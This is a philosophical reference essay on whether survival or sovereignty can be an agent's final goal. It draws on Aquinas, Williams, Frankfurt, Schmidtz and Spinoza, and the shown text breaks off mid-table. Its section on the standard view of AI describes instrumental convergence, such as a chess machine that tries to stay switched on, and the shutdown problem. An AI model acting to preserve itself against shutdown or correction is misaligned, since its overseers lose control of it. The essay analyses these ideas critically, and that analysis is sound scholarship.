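# Whether self-preservation or sovereignty can be an agent's final goal

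## What a final goal is and what would make one circular

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whether or not it serves anything else. Older writers call it a last end or a highest end, and writers on artificial intelligence often call it a terminal goal. Happiness, knowledge and the welfare of one's children are familiar candidates, while self-preservation and autonomy are less obvious ones. Self-preservation means keeping oneself in existence, under some account of what the self is. Autonomy means governing oneself by one's own judgement or law. Sovereignty is the extreme form of autonomy, in which the agent answers to no higher authority, not even its own past decisions.

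People ascribe the goals of self-preservation and sovereignty to animals, persons, states and, more recently, machines. Survival and independence are useful for so many other goals that we usually don't need to ask whether an agent also wants them for their own sake. The question matters for an agent that wants nothing else, or nothing else as much. Someone who wants above all to go on existing, or to go on deciding for herself, wants to be in a certain condition herself, whereas a bridge she wanted over the river could stand without her. This can make her goal seem circular, though "circular" can mean several different things here.

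### Final goals, instrumental goals and constitutive aims

An instrumental goal is one that an agent has only because it serves something else the agent wants. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* uses the example of an umbrella. A person who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put one up, but that reason disappears if the umbrella is full of holes or if she would like to get wet. An instrumental reason therefore needs both a goal and a real connection between the act and the goal. Staying dry is probably instrumental too, because she has an interview to get to. By contrast, a person who plays a song again because she likes hearing it wants to hear it for its own sake.

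The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation) that every chain of "what for?" must end somewhere. He held that the last end comes first in the order of intention because it moves the agent to want everything else in the chain, so without it the agent would not begin to want anything. He also held that a person can have only one last end at a time, since a last end must satisfy desire so fully that nothing outside it remains to want.

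Present-day writers on artificial agents use "final goal" in a weaker sense, as this report does from here on. In this sense, an agent can have several final goals and trade them off. The difference matters for survival because it is much easier to believe that someone values her own survival partly for itself than that she wants everything else, including her friends and her work, for the sake of surviving.

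*Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (Katsafanas 2018) defines an aim as constitutive of an activity if every instance of the activity has that aim, and having it is part of what makes something an instance. For example, someone who moves chess pieces legally but doesn't try to achieve checkmate, or at least a draw, is not playing chess. Katsafanas would treat a parent losing to a child on purpose as a more complex version of the game, in which a further aim overrules the usual one, rather than as a counterexample.

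An activity's constitutive aim can differ from the final goal of the person doing it. A professional chess player aims at checkmate because chess requires it, and plays for the prize money. Some philosophers hold that action itself has a constitutive aim, a theory that becomes important for agents said to make themselves. Even if they are right, a further step is needed to show that this aim gives agents reasons. Katsafanas relies on a principle he calls Success: if an activity aims at something, that thing is a standard of success for it and generates reasons. Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, objects that "success" in this sense just means getting what one aimed at, which does not yet show why anyone ought to care. The objection seems right as far as it goes. If every agent necessarily aimed at its own survival, that would explain why the standard applies to all agents, but not whether any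 of them had good reason to meet it.

An aim in chess can be described formally or substantively. "Winning" is a formal aim because it names success without specifying what success consists of, so a beginner who knows only that she should win cannot choose between two moves. "Checkmating the opponent's king" is a substantive aim because it specifies what winning consists of.

### Goals that are never finished

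Programmers of autonomous agents distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals. A Mars rover that has to carry out an experiment has an achievement goal, which it drops once the experiment is over. A rover that has to keep its battery above a certain charge has a maintenance goal, which it can fail at any time and never completes.

Survival is an ongoing goal, with no point at which it is complete. Living to one's hundredth birthday is a different goal, because an agent that wanted only to reach that birthday would have no further use for life the day after. Autonomy is also ongoing. A colony declares independence on a particular date, but the task of staying independent has no end date. Survival and autonomy differ in what happens after a failure. A prisoner can regain her freedom, but a dead agent does not ordinarily get another chance (whether a restored copy would count depends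 on what the self is).

A maintenance goal may also require no action for long stretches. If nothing threatens an agent whose only goal is to survive, that goal gives it no reason to choose one safe action over another.

### Three questions in the word "coherent"

The question of whether survival is a coherent final goal can be about specification, ranking, or reasons. The specification question is whether the description of the goal picks out anything definite. The ranking question is whether that description determines which of two options serves the goal better. The reasons question is whether an agent could have reason to hold the goal. A goal can pass one of these tests and fail another.

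Ranking is harder than it looks. Suppose an agent that wants only to survive can choose between a treatment that gives it exactly 100 more years and a gamble with a 50% chance of 300 more years and a 50% chance of immediate death. "Survive" could mean any of the following.

| What "survive" means | Safe treatment | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected further years | 100 | 150 | Gamble |
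| Maximise the chance of being alive in 50 years | 1 | 0.5 | Safe treatment |
| Maximise the chance of being alive in 200 years | 0 | 0.5 | Gamble |
| Maximise the chance of living forever | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Each row describes a definite goal, and "survive" could mean any of them. The goal in the last row is to live forever, which gives an agent no reason to prefer one option over another if it certainly cannot live forever.

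Decision theorists usually assume that an agent's goal has already been specified. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, represents an agent's desires as a function *D* that assigns a real number *D*(*W*) to each way *W* the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the desires better. The agent then prefers the act with the highest expected value. For a survival goal, *D*(*W*) could be the number of years the agent exists in *W*. This function ranks the worlds, but to define it we must already have decided which worlds contain the agent and for how long, and that is the hard part if the agent can be copied, merged or gradually rebuilt.

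Whether an agent has reason to hold a goal is a separate question. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares in the ordinary way about pain on every future day except Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest discomfort on Wednesday. His preferences are definite and rank his options, but many people would deny that he has reason to hold them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the case to distinguish intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, from rationality in any richer sense. Parfit's man could be very intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

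### Kinds of circularity

The complaint that a goal is circular needs sorting in the same way. The sorting that follows, with its labels, is this reference's own.

A goal is *definitionally circular* when its content refers back to the goal itself, so that nothing definite has been described. Suppose a club's charter gives as its sole purpose "to advance the purposes of the club". No member could tell from the charter whether to plant trees or cut them down. A goal can refer to the agent's own goals without being circular. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that certain values, such as compassion, motivate. This is a goal about goals, but it is not circular because compassion has content of its own. A goal whose only content is the preservation of that same goal is circular because it has no such independent content.

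*Justificatory circularity* is a fault in the reason someone gives for a goal. Suppose a politician says she wants to stay in office because only then can she go on holding office. Her goal is definite, but her reason does not support it, because it counts only for someone who already wants the same thing. If she had said "I just want to", she would have given no reason, so there would be nothing circular in her answer. A final goal by definition serves no further goal, so the lack of one cannot be a fault peculiar to survival.

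Some philosophers also doubt that every circle of reasons is bad. Sharon Street, as Katsafanas reports her view, holds that people justify each value by appeal to other values and that nothing outside the whole set supports it, so the best justification available is that the values cohere. If so, a person may value her life for her friendships and her friendships for what they add to her life without reasoning badly. It is harder to see how this helps a goal that stands alone, because such a goal has no other values to cohere with.

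*Constitutive circularity* occurs when an agent must already exist in order to do the thing that is supposed to bring it into existence. For example, if only a committee may appoint its members, including the first ones, it will never have any members. This fault would threaten any claim that an agent creates itself by its own choice.

A *causal loop*, a process whose effects help to keep it going, resembles all of these but is harmless. In metabolism, for example, a cell's enzymes help to build the parts that the cell needs to make more enzymes. This involves no logical fault, because earlier enzymes help to produce later ones.

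Putting dates on the steps is a fair way to tell the cases apart. It fully resolves the puzzle about the cell, but it doesn't help with the club, whose purpose is still empty, or the committee, which still has no first member. The politician is an in-between case. Holding office on Monday may be a means to holding it on Tuesday, so there is an instrumental reason to hold it each day, but this gives no reason for wanting the whole series of days in office. The same is true of an agent that eats today to be alive tomorrow, when it will eat again. Its behaviour involves an ordinary causal loop. Whether its goal is also circular depends on what it wants the whole series for, and on whether a final goal needs a further purpose.

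### The standard view in the theory of artificial agents

Most writing on self-preservation in artificial agents treats it as a means. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; in print 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection. These are tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's later note, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), summarizes the argument with the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine can't play once it is off, so it should try to stay on, even if nobody programmed self-preservation into it.

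Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent whose goal extends into the future can, in many scenarios, make that goal more likely if it is still around to act, so it has an instrumental reason to preserve itself. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarked that filing a tax return is useful for almost any plan a person may have, yet nobody speaks of a drive to file one.

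He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Together, the two theses imply that one can expect a system to have reason to survive even without knowing what it ultimately wants.

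*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls this body of thought the "standard model", and recent restatements keep its structure. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), for instance, puts self-preservation on the list because a system usually has to be running when its goal is achieved, and explicitly not because life is desirable in itself.

Scholars disagree about how much the convergence thesis predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that agents may have many goals at once. Survival might serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so a premise about single goals is not enough to predict what the agent will do. Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main accounts yields the alarming conclusions. Gallow draws the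 agent's desires at random from the space of all possible desires and finds no general bias towards survival. (An agent whose only goal is to die is an easy counterexample.) He does find a bias towards keeping one's present desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires keeping them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds truth in the related claim about power but concludes that it may predict little until one knows something about the agent's final goals.

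The thesis's more modest claim, that staying in existence would help with a great many goals, holds up fairly well against these objections. The inference from that claim to what an agent will probably do is much weaker. Both concern survival as a means to other goals.

The standard view covers survival as a final goal only briefly. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motivation often place some final value on their own survival, and that artificial agents need not. He therefore allows survival as a final goal, and the orthogonality thesis would allow it at any level of intelligence. His caveats to the thesis are that complex motivations take up memory, that a set of motivations may have to connect with an agent's decision-making before the agent can be said to have it, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He does not ask whether a proposed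 final goal is well formed, though the thesis presupposes that it is. No amount of planning skill would help an agent advance the purposes of the club, because that goal gives the agent nothing to plan for.

This gap matters little as long as survival is a means to another goal. The chess machine doesn't need a precise definition of "itself", because any successor that will go on playing good chess is good enough. Bostrom makes a similar point about software agents, which can copy themselves and switch bodies, and for which the survival of a particular implementation need not matter much. An agent that wants to survive for its own sake has no other goal to help it decide what counts as itself, so it has to decide from the idea of survival alone.

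## Whether survival must be for the sake of something else

An agent that wants survival for its own sake has no further purpose for surviving. Some philosophers think it must have one. Aquinas gives a short argument for this in *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, a part of the *Summa Theologica* in which he rejects wealth, honour, fame and power as candidates for the last end. He discusses survival when he turns to the goods of the body. An imagined objector claims that all things desire existence most of all, so happiness must lie in whatever keeps a person in existence, such as health.

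### The captain and the ship

Aquinas replies with an argument that has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a thing exists for the sake of something else, its last end cannot be its own preservation. A ship is for sailing, so its captain does not make keeping it intact his last end.
2. As a captain has charge of a ship, a person's will and reason have charge of that person.
3. A person exists for the sake of something else, because man is not the highest good.
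4. So the last end of a person's will and reason cannot be to keep that person in existence.

The ship is a convincing example because we know what ships are for. Owners would have good reason to dismiss a captain who kept their ship in harbour for thirty years to protect it from storms. But this shows only what the captain ought to aim at, given his job, and he could want something else. Suppose a man keeps an old boat in a barn, with no plan to sail it or show it to anyone, because he wants it not to rot. He may have missed the point of boats, but he wants the boat preserved for its own sake. Similarly, Aquinas could show at most that someone who lives only to survive has missed the point of being human, not that no such person exists.

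Even that much depends on the premise that people exist for the sake of something else, and "man is not the highest good" is weak support for it. A pebble isn't the highest good either, and few people today would conclude that it must exist for the sake of something else. Aquinas can take this step because of what he believes about creation. Earlier in the *Summa Theologica*, he compares things without reason to an arrow flying towards a target the archer chose, and holds that God uses all such things as instruments. Unlike arrows, people direct themselves, but in his view they are still naturally ordered towards an end they did not invent.

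The argument does not apply to a being that has no purpose outside itself. For Aquinas, only God is such a being, and God cannot cease to exist, so he has nothing to preserve. Someone who thinks that nobody made human beings for a purpose will say that we are all such beings. Survival could then still be our last end, though this doesn't show that it is, or that we have a last end at all. One could try to repair the argument by saying that people have an internal purpose, such as exercising their abilities, and must survive to fulfil it. That may be right, but it would need its own defence. The ship example wouldn't help, because a ship gets its purpose from the people who use it.

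In his replies to objectors, Aquinas also gives an argument that does not rely on an outside purpose. A creature's existence is limited, so it is better with something added. Living things are better than things that merely exist, and intelligent things are better than things that merely live. Aquinas thinks everything desires its own perfection, and a last end in his sense leaves nothing further to want. Bare survival therefore cannot be the last end of any creature, because a creature that had secured it would still want, for example, to understand things. This argument counts against survival as a last end in Aquinas's sense, but not against survival as one final goal among several.

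### Artefacts and the ends people give them

Ships are artefacts, so if Aquinas's principle holds anywhere, it should hold for machines. Willem Fourie's *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* offers a way to apply it to AI systems, using Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces because of what it is. A bed is for sleeping on only because people make it and use it that way, and its wood has no tendency of its own to become a bed. On Fourie's account, an AI system is like the bed, though much more complicated. People impose its ends through design, training and deployment, while its silicon conducts electricity as silicon does anywhere.

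Fourie treats survival as being for the sake of something else. He explains self-preservation through what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning what has to be the case if a given end is to come about. Someone who wants a house needs bricks and beams or something like them, though these aren't necessary in themselves. In the same way, a system with an end that takes a long time to reach may need to keep running and hold on to resources. Fourie concludes that developers should expect and manage such goals, since they are not removable bugs. One measure he mentions is shortening the system's planning horizon, which makes sense on his account because a system that has to finish a task in ten minutes has little use for existing next year.

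Even so, it doesn't follow that an artefact could never have survival as a final goal. Fourie himself holds that artefacts have no inner principle that keeps them to their intended functions. A horse cannot become a cow, but people can repurpose an artefact, and an artefact working as its actual structure determines can still do something its makers never meant. Makers can also impose conflicting ends at different levels, such as one in training and another in deployment. So people's purpose in building a system doesn't settle what its behaviour is organised around.

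People could even give a system survival as its final goal. Suppose a researcher trains a program to keep itself running for as long as possible because she wants to study how it does so. The program exists for her research, but research plays no part in its own planning, where every other step is a means to keep running. If the program has goals at all, survival is its final goal. (Fourie asks readers to take talk of an AI system's goals as a description of how it functions, so his account leaves open whether it wants anything.) Similarly, a couple may have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, and the child may grow up wanting only to play the cello.

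### Williams and Frankfurt on reasons to go on living

Bernard Williams approached the question through a person's own desires, so he didn't need to assume that people have a purpose. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay on why immortality would be undesirable, he imagined a man deciding whether to go on living. Scripter (2024) sets out the argument in *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living*. Many of the man's desires don't help him decide. He may want a coffee, or want to wash the dishes, but only on the assumption that he will be alive. Williams calls these desires conditional. Gorman (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to keep wearing youthful clothes if she lives into her nineties, which gives her no reason to live that long.

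A categorical desire does not depend on a person assuming that they will be alive, so it can help them decide whether to go on living. The man may want to see his daughter grow up or to finish a piece of work. Williams later called the concerns that play this role "ground projects". He thought that a person usually has a cluster of them, and that they can include relationships.

The distinction between conditional and categorical desires is separate from the distinction between final and instrumental ones. People want to be free of toothache for its own sake, but this is usually a conditional desire, since death would also end toothache. A woman who wants to live long enough to pay off her family's debts has a categorical desire for something she wants only as a means. Showing that a desire gives someone a reason to live therefore doesn't show whether its object is a final goal.

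Williams also accepted that people have a categorical desire simply to stay alive. He even thought that humanity would wither if this drive were not stronger than the reasons people can see for living. But he argued that once a person seriously asks whether to go on and tries to work out the answer, the bare desire to stay alive needs support from a desire for something else, even if this is only the desire to have future desires and satisfy them.

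In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) replies that Williams has things backward. He describes self-preservation as perhaps "the most commanding, the most protean, and the least questioned of our final ends". In his view, people want worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. When we hear that a man fought off an attacker, he argues, we accept that the man had a reason without needing to ask about his projects. Frankfurt thinks Williams's description fits only seriously depressed people, who need something to push them from one moment to the next.

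Frankfurt also explains how survival can be a source of reasons without being based on any. Children are ordinarily valuable to their parents because their parents love them, rather than loved because their parents have noticed that they are exceptionally valuable. This love gives the parents reasons to act. Frankfurt thinks that we love living in the same way, presumably as a result of natural selection. We can love living without enjoying it, and many people endure great suffering to stay alive. He says that people who are so miserable that they want to die hate the misery, and would rather end that than end their lives.

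The self-defence example is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone has projects and we may be assuming that the man has some. Boredom also explains why people want something to do, but not why they care about the particular things they do, or why a mother loves her daughter.

A harder case for Frankfurt is an offer of forty more years in a dreamless coma, followed by death without waking. Neither misery nor boredom could explain why someone turned the offer down, since those years would contain neither. Yet many people would probably see nothing in it worth having. If so, what they love is living in some fuller sense than remaining alive. They could still want this for its own sake, and want it before they had any particular project, but "survival" would be a misleading name for it.

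Scripter offers two replies on Williams's behalf. The first is that in Frankfurt's own theory of meaning, love supplies the final ends that give people something to do, and these ends look a lot like ground projects. The second is Williams's point that the bare desire to live fails when questioned. This reply is strong when the questioner is really in doubt. His desire to live no longer settles the matter for him, so answering "because you want to live" is circular because it repeats what he is unsure of.

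But most people are not in that position, and the further reasons for any final goal eventually run out. So Williams gives good grounds for thinking that a bare desire to live is often not enough for a person who has begun to doubt it, but he does not show that it can't be a final goal. Frankfurt does not claim that it is the only one. His list of things people cannot help caring about also includes health, some contact with other people and freedom from chronic suffering, and he accepts that a person may have entirely convincing reasons to prefer death.

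Scripter himself thinks both men miss something that he finds in the work of the philosopher Masahiro Morioka. Morioka describes a "joy of life" that people can feel just when the framework of their lives has collapsed. One of his examples is a smoker who gets through withdrawal and finds she can live without cigarettes. Such cases are some evidence that projects are not all that makes life worth living. But they aren't evidence that bare survival is enough, because Morioka describes joy at growth and transformation, in which an old self breaks up and a new one takes its place.

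### Choosing something to live for

Williams and Frankfurt disagree about whether projects or the desire to live comes first. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes how projects and the desire to live could support each other. He starts from the puzzle that if rational choice consists of finding means to one's ends, it seems nobody can rationally choose a final end, because a final end isn't a means to anything.

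Schmidtz's solution is to separate the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. A teenager called Kate wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek for midwifery, because Kate achieves it by acquiring other ends.

Schmidtz denies that this makes surgery a means to having a career. If Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. Once she is settled in surgery, by contrast, she has achieved the goal of settling on a career and no longer pursues it, yet she still has her reasons for operating on people. Schmidtz admits that some people keep pursuing their careers as a means to something else, but his argument requires only that others don't.

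Schmidtz uses survival to explain why people want things to live for. Finding them strengthens a person's will to survive and so improves her chances of surviving. This explanation could simply treat survival as a final end that biology gives us, but Schmidtz goes further because the will to survive varies in strength over a lifetime, partly as a result of a person's own choices. He says that bare survival is "too thin to sustain itself as a corpus of ends", and that our commitment to it will decay unless survival becomes useful for something else.

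As Kate acquires a profession and a marriage, she gains reasons to stay alive that she lacked when she acted on instinct. She took up these things partly because they helped her survive, but survival then becomes a means to them. Schmidtz compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. A desire to be happy or to avoid boredom could start the process instead.

Schmidtz acknowledges that this is a circle, but says it isn't vicious because its links have empirical content. As a causal history, the circle is harmless. Kate wants to live at sixteen, finds surgery at twenty, and at forty wants to live partly so that she can go on operating. It is less clear that the circle justifies the whole set of ends. Schmidtz argues that once every link has a justification, there is nothing left to justify. But if two strangers vouch for each other, each has a reference,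 and a landlord still has no reason to trust either. This problem matters little for Schmidtz's main purpose, which is to show how a person could rationally choose a final end in light of the ends she already had. It does mean that the circle gives someone outside it little reason to adopt its ends, and Schmidtz concedes that the argument can't begin for a person who has no desire to live, unless some other desire can play the same role.

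Schmidtz's account also implies that an agent whose only goal is to survive might do well to acquire other final goals, including some it would die for. Suppose Kate has nothing to live for and an 80% chance of being alive in twenty years. A vocation would raise this to 92%, because she would take better care of herself, but it would also bring a 4% chance of dying from an infection caught at work from a patient. If we simply subtract the added risk, her chance is 88%, so she should take up the vocation if survival is all that matters to her. Afterwards she may care more about her patients than about her own life. This involves no contradiction, because her goals have changed. Schmidtz sees a similar pattern in evolution. Organisms whose only instinct was to replicate would be bad at it, and they do better with separate desires to survive, eat and have sex.

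Schmidtz's argument depends on human psychology. Kate gains from having something to live for because her will to live would otherwise weaken. An agent whose commitment to survival never weakened would not need other goals to sustain it. The argument therefore explains why survival seldom remains a person's only final goal, but leaves open whether survival could be the only final goal of some other kind of agent.

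Schmidtz's distinction between choosing and pursuing a goal can support the case for survival as a final goal. A severely depressed father might, for his children's sake, try to recover his desire to live. If he succeeds, he will again want to live for its own sake, and he may still want to after his children leave home. Survival is then a final goal for him, even though he had a further reason for acquiring it. The example doesn't depend on all final goals having begun as means, and Schmidtz allows that people are simply drawn to some ends.

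### The claim that survival is the only end of living things

Of the arguments so far, only Aquinas's would rule out survival as a final goal altogether, and it applies only to a last end in his demanding sense or to beings that exist for the sake of something else. In *A Defense of Egoism*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Riverside, Ho (2017) takes nearly the opposite position, that every living thing, including every human being, has survival as its only ultimate end.

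Ho argues against a view that goes back to Aristotle and that Michael Thompson, Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse have developed in recent decades. On this view, the end of a living thing is to be a full instance of its species. For a wolf, this would involve surviving, but also flourishing, reproducing and helping other wolves, in the way that wolves do. Thompson supports the view by arguing that we cannot explain what makes some region of space and time a living thing without appealing to its species, or "life-form". If so, nobody could work out what is good for a wolf from its individual nature alone. Ho replies that Thompson's case for life-forms fails, and that life-forms would not cover every kind of excellence in living things anyway.

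Ho argues that survival is a living thing's only ultimate end. He claims that facts outside a living thing are irrelevant to its ultimate end, and he uses this to exclude helping others and reproducing. He accepts that the growth and self-sustenance of the living thing as a whole belong to its end, but argues that growth is a form of self-sustenance and that self-sustenance is survival. From this he argues that human well-being consists only in survival and that self-interest is the only standard of morally right action.

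The argument depends mostly on the claim that outside facts are irrelevant, and some animals make that claim hard to accept. Sockeye salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. On the species view, the salmon has simply done what salmon do. If survival is the salmon's only end, it spends its last weeks working against that end. Ho could fairly answer that natural selection explains why salmon behave this way without making it good for the salmon. But natural selection equally explains why salmon keep themselves alive until then, so he would need some other reason to count only the self-preserving behaviour as the salmon's end.

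The claim about well-being is even harder to believe. Aquinas argues that happiness cannot lie in bodily goods, because elephants outlive people but people surpass the other animals in happiness. Ho could reply that each living thing should survive as the thing it is and need not outlast other species. Comparisons between people are harder to answer. Suppose one sister dies at 85 after a happy life and the other dies at 90 after decades of loneliness and pain. If well-being is only survival, and more years mean more of it, the second sister had the better life.

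Ho does not claim that people pursue only their own survival. He rejects psychological egoism, the theory that everyone is ultimately motivated by self-interest, and says his argument doesn't depend on it. So even if he were right about the end of every living thing, a painter could ruin her health for her work and want above all to finish it. Ho would have to say that she was acting against her own good, much as Aquinas would say of someone who lived only to survive, but neither judgment would show what the person wanted.

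## What the surviving self is

An agent that wants to survive for its own sake still needs some account of what has to survive. Baruch Spinoza's famous account looks circular. In part III of the *Ethics* (1677), he holds that each thing, so far as it is "in itself", strives to persevere in its being (proposition 6), and that this striving (*conatus* in Latin) is nothing but the thing's actual essence (proposition 7). If a thing's being is its essence, and its essence is its striving, then a thing seems to strive to keep striving, and we still don't know what it is striving for.

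### Spinoza's striving and its content

Striving in this sense need not involve a mind. Lin points out in *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire* that Spinoza ascribes it to moving bodies, and speaks of "will" only when he relates striving to the mind alone. In proposition 6, "in itself" means independent of outside causes. Lin reads the proposition as the strong claim that each thing does whatever it can to stay in existence. The weaker claim that a thing does only what helps it would let us infer that a deer's running helps the deer, but not that a deer will run whenever running would help. Lin argues that Spinoza needs the strong claim because he later infers that we strive to destroy whatever hurts us.

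The apparent circle would be a serious fault in Spinoza's system. Bender (2023), in *Spinoza on the Essences of Singular Things*, reads Spinoza as holding that each singular thing has its own unique essence. But if each thing's essence were only to strive to go on striving, nothing in their essences would distinguish a stone from a deer. So an essence must consist of more than striving to go on striving.

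Viljanen, in *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine*, finds the extra content in Spinoza's theory of definitions. A proper definition shows how to produce a thing, and the thing's properties follow from it. A circle, for example, is the figure that a line traces when one end is fixed and the other moves around it, so all its radii are equal. Viljanen argues that a thing's "being" includes the effects that follow from its essence, so to persevere in being is to go on producing those effects. In an earlier book Spinoza had written that things strive to persist in their present *state*, and Viljanen thinks the change to "being" was significant.

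His reading also helps explain Spinoza's puzzling claim that a free person never acts deceitfully, even to escape death. If honesty follows from a free person's nature, a lie might prolong her life while making her less fully what she is. Viljanen still thinks things strive to prolong their existence. He criticises Andrew Youpa for holding that the conatus has nothing to do with duration and is only a striving to be more active and autonomous.

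Lin stays closer to ordinary survival. He takes an essence to be the necessary and sufficient conditions for a thing's existence, so a thing perseveres as long as it meets those conditions. This breaks the circle only if we can identify the conditions, and Spinoza's general definition of essence doesn't specify them for any particular thing. Bender adds that an essence explains a thing's other necessary features, as rationality was traditionally supposed to explain why humans can laugh. He also reports that commentators disagree about whether "formal" essences exist independently of the "actual" essences that realise them. If they do, the formal essence could supply the content, since proposition 7 identifies striving only with the actual essence. If the two are aspects of one thing, as some commentators think, this solution is less straightforward.

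Spinoza gives a more concrete answer for human bodies. A body stays the same body as long as its parts pass their motions to one another in a fixed proportion, and it dies when that proportion changes, even if it doesn't become a corpse. He mentions a Spanish poet who recovered from an illness but had forgotten so much of his life that he would not believe he had written his own plays. Spinoza hesitates to call him the same man.

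All of these proposals avoid circularity by defining the thing without mentioning its striving. Such a definition is easy to give for a geometric circle and at least imaginable for a body, but nobody has written one for an individual person.

How we describe a thing also affects what counts as self-destruction. Spinoza's argument for proposition 6 relies on the claim that only an outside cause can destroy a thing. A program containing a timer that will erase it on 31 December seems set to destroy itself. According to the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory*, Spinoza would treat an apparently self-destructive thing as at least two things, so the timer would not belong to the program's essence. This protects his claim but makes it harder to test, because he could redescribe any counterexample in the same way.

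Jonathan Bennett objected that even if nothing destroys itself, it doesn't follow that everything resists destruction. A pebble may contain nothing that would break it and still not resist a hammer. Lin and Viljanen answer with Spinoza's premise that each thing expresses God's power in a limited way. Viljanen argues that a power that gave way at the first obstacle would hardly be a power at all. Readers who reject the premise about God have little reason to think that all things strive to survive, but they can still accept Spinoza's point that we need to define what it is that survives.

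### A goal that refers only to itself

Without such a definition, a survival goal may have no content. Suppose an agent has one final goal, G, whose full statement is "that I go on pursuing G". To find out what the agent wants, we can replace G with its definition:

- G is the goal that I go on pursuing G.
- G is the goal that I go on pursuing the goal that I go on pursuing G.
- G is the goal that I go on pursuing the goal that I go on pursuing the goal that I go on pursuing G.

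Each replacement makes the sentence longer and leaves a G at the end, but this alone doesn't prove that G is empty. Replacing *x* with its definition in *x* = 1 + *x*/2 would never end either, yet only 2 satisfies that equation, whereas every number satisfies *x* = *x*. So we need to know whether the definition of G picks out one goal.

The definition doesn't determine what G is. Imagine that the agent lives in a monastery and has time each morning either to ring the bell or to water the garden. Suppose, for simplicity, that pursuing either routine just means carrying it out. If G means "that I go on ringing the bell", the definition holds, because an agent that goes on pursuing this goal goes on ringing the bell. But "that I go on watering the garden" fits the definition equally well, so an agent that knows only the definition has no way to choose between the two.

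The sentence "this sentence is true" has the same defect. It states only its own truth, so we can suppose that it is true or that it is false without contradiction, and no fact decides between the two. (The more famous "this sentence is false" has the opposite problem, since both suppositions lead to a contradiction.) Self-reference alone does not cause the defect, because "this sentence has five words" also refers to itself, and anyone can check it by counting.

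Whatever G turns out to be, the agent should avoid being destroyed, because it has to exist in order to pursue anything. A defender of G might reply that this gives G some content, but the content comes from the word "I". If we can already tell whether the agent exists, we could state its goal as "that I go on existing" and leave G out. If we can identify the agent only as whatever pursues G, we still have not said what G is.

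We can remove the problem by describing the agent independently. Let S be the goal that a program, specified by its full code, keeps running on at least one machine. This definition doesn't mention S. An agent with this goal may also want to go on pursuing S, since that would probably help keep the program running. If we replace S in "that I go on pursuing S" with its definition, no S remains, and we know what the agent wants.

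### How a program can refer to its own code

A program can have goal S about its own code without bringing the regress back. The regress would return if the program had to contain its entire text, because that text would have to contain the entire text again, and so on. But a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, now usually called the recursion theorem, implies that a program can work with its own text without containing a complete copy of it. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be any computable function of a program's text *x* and an input *y*. Then there is a program *e* that, given any input *y*, computes *f*(*e*, *y*). So if a program can compute something from a program's text it is given, some program can compute the same thing from its own text without being given it.

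The trick is easier to see with a robot whose program is two pages long. Page 1 contains the robot's instructions, and page 2 contains only a copy of page 1. One of the instructions is "To write out your whole program, copy page 2 twice." The two pages have the same text, so the two copies together reproduce the whole program. There is no regress, because page 2 doesn't have to contain a copy of itself.

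Page 1 could also include an instruction for the robot to compare this text with the program stored on another machine and repair any differences. The robot would then be preserving its own code in a definite sense. In some formal models, agents receive rewards for keeping their code intact.

The theorem doesn't rescue G. It also guarantees that a program exists with the instruction "work out what this program would output, and output that". Any output would be consistent with the instruction, but a machine that followed it literally would run the program inside itself, then again inside that, and so on forever, without outputting anything. The theorem also doesn't show that a program's code is what matters for its survival.

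### Four candidates for the self

Suppose a program manages bookings for a small hotel and runs on a computer in the basement. Its final goal is to keep the rooms full, and it remembers past guests and has a particular way of dealing with them. At least four things could be the program's self: the computer, the code (including the numerical settings that training adjusts), its final goals, or the continuity of its memory and character.

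The hotel's engineers might do any one of four things to the program. They could copy it, memories included, to a computer in another town and leave the original running. They could pause it for the winter and restart it in spring. They could retrain it to aim for the guests' comfort instead of full rooms, and leave its memories and manner mostly unchanged. Or they could delete it from the basement computer while a copy made the day before runs in another town.

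| What has to survive | Copying | Pausing | Retraining | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Survives in the basement only | Survives | Survives | Survives, as a computer without the program |
| Code | Survives in both towns | Survives, but doesn't run until spring | Does not survive | Survives in the other town |
| Goals | Survive in both towns | Survive in storage, with nothing pursuing them until spring | Do not survive | Survive in the other town |
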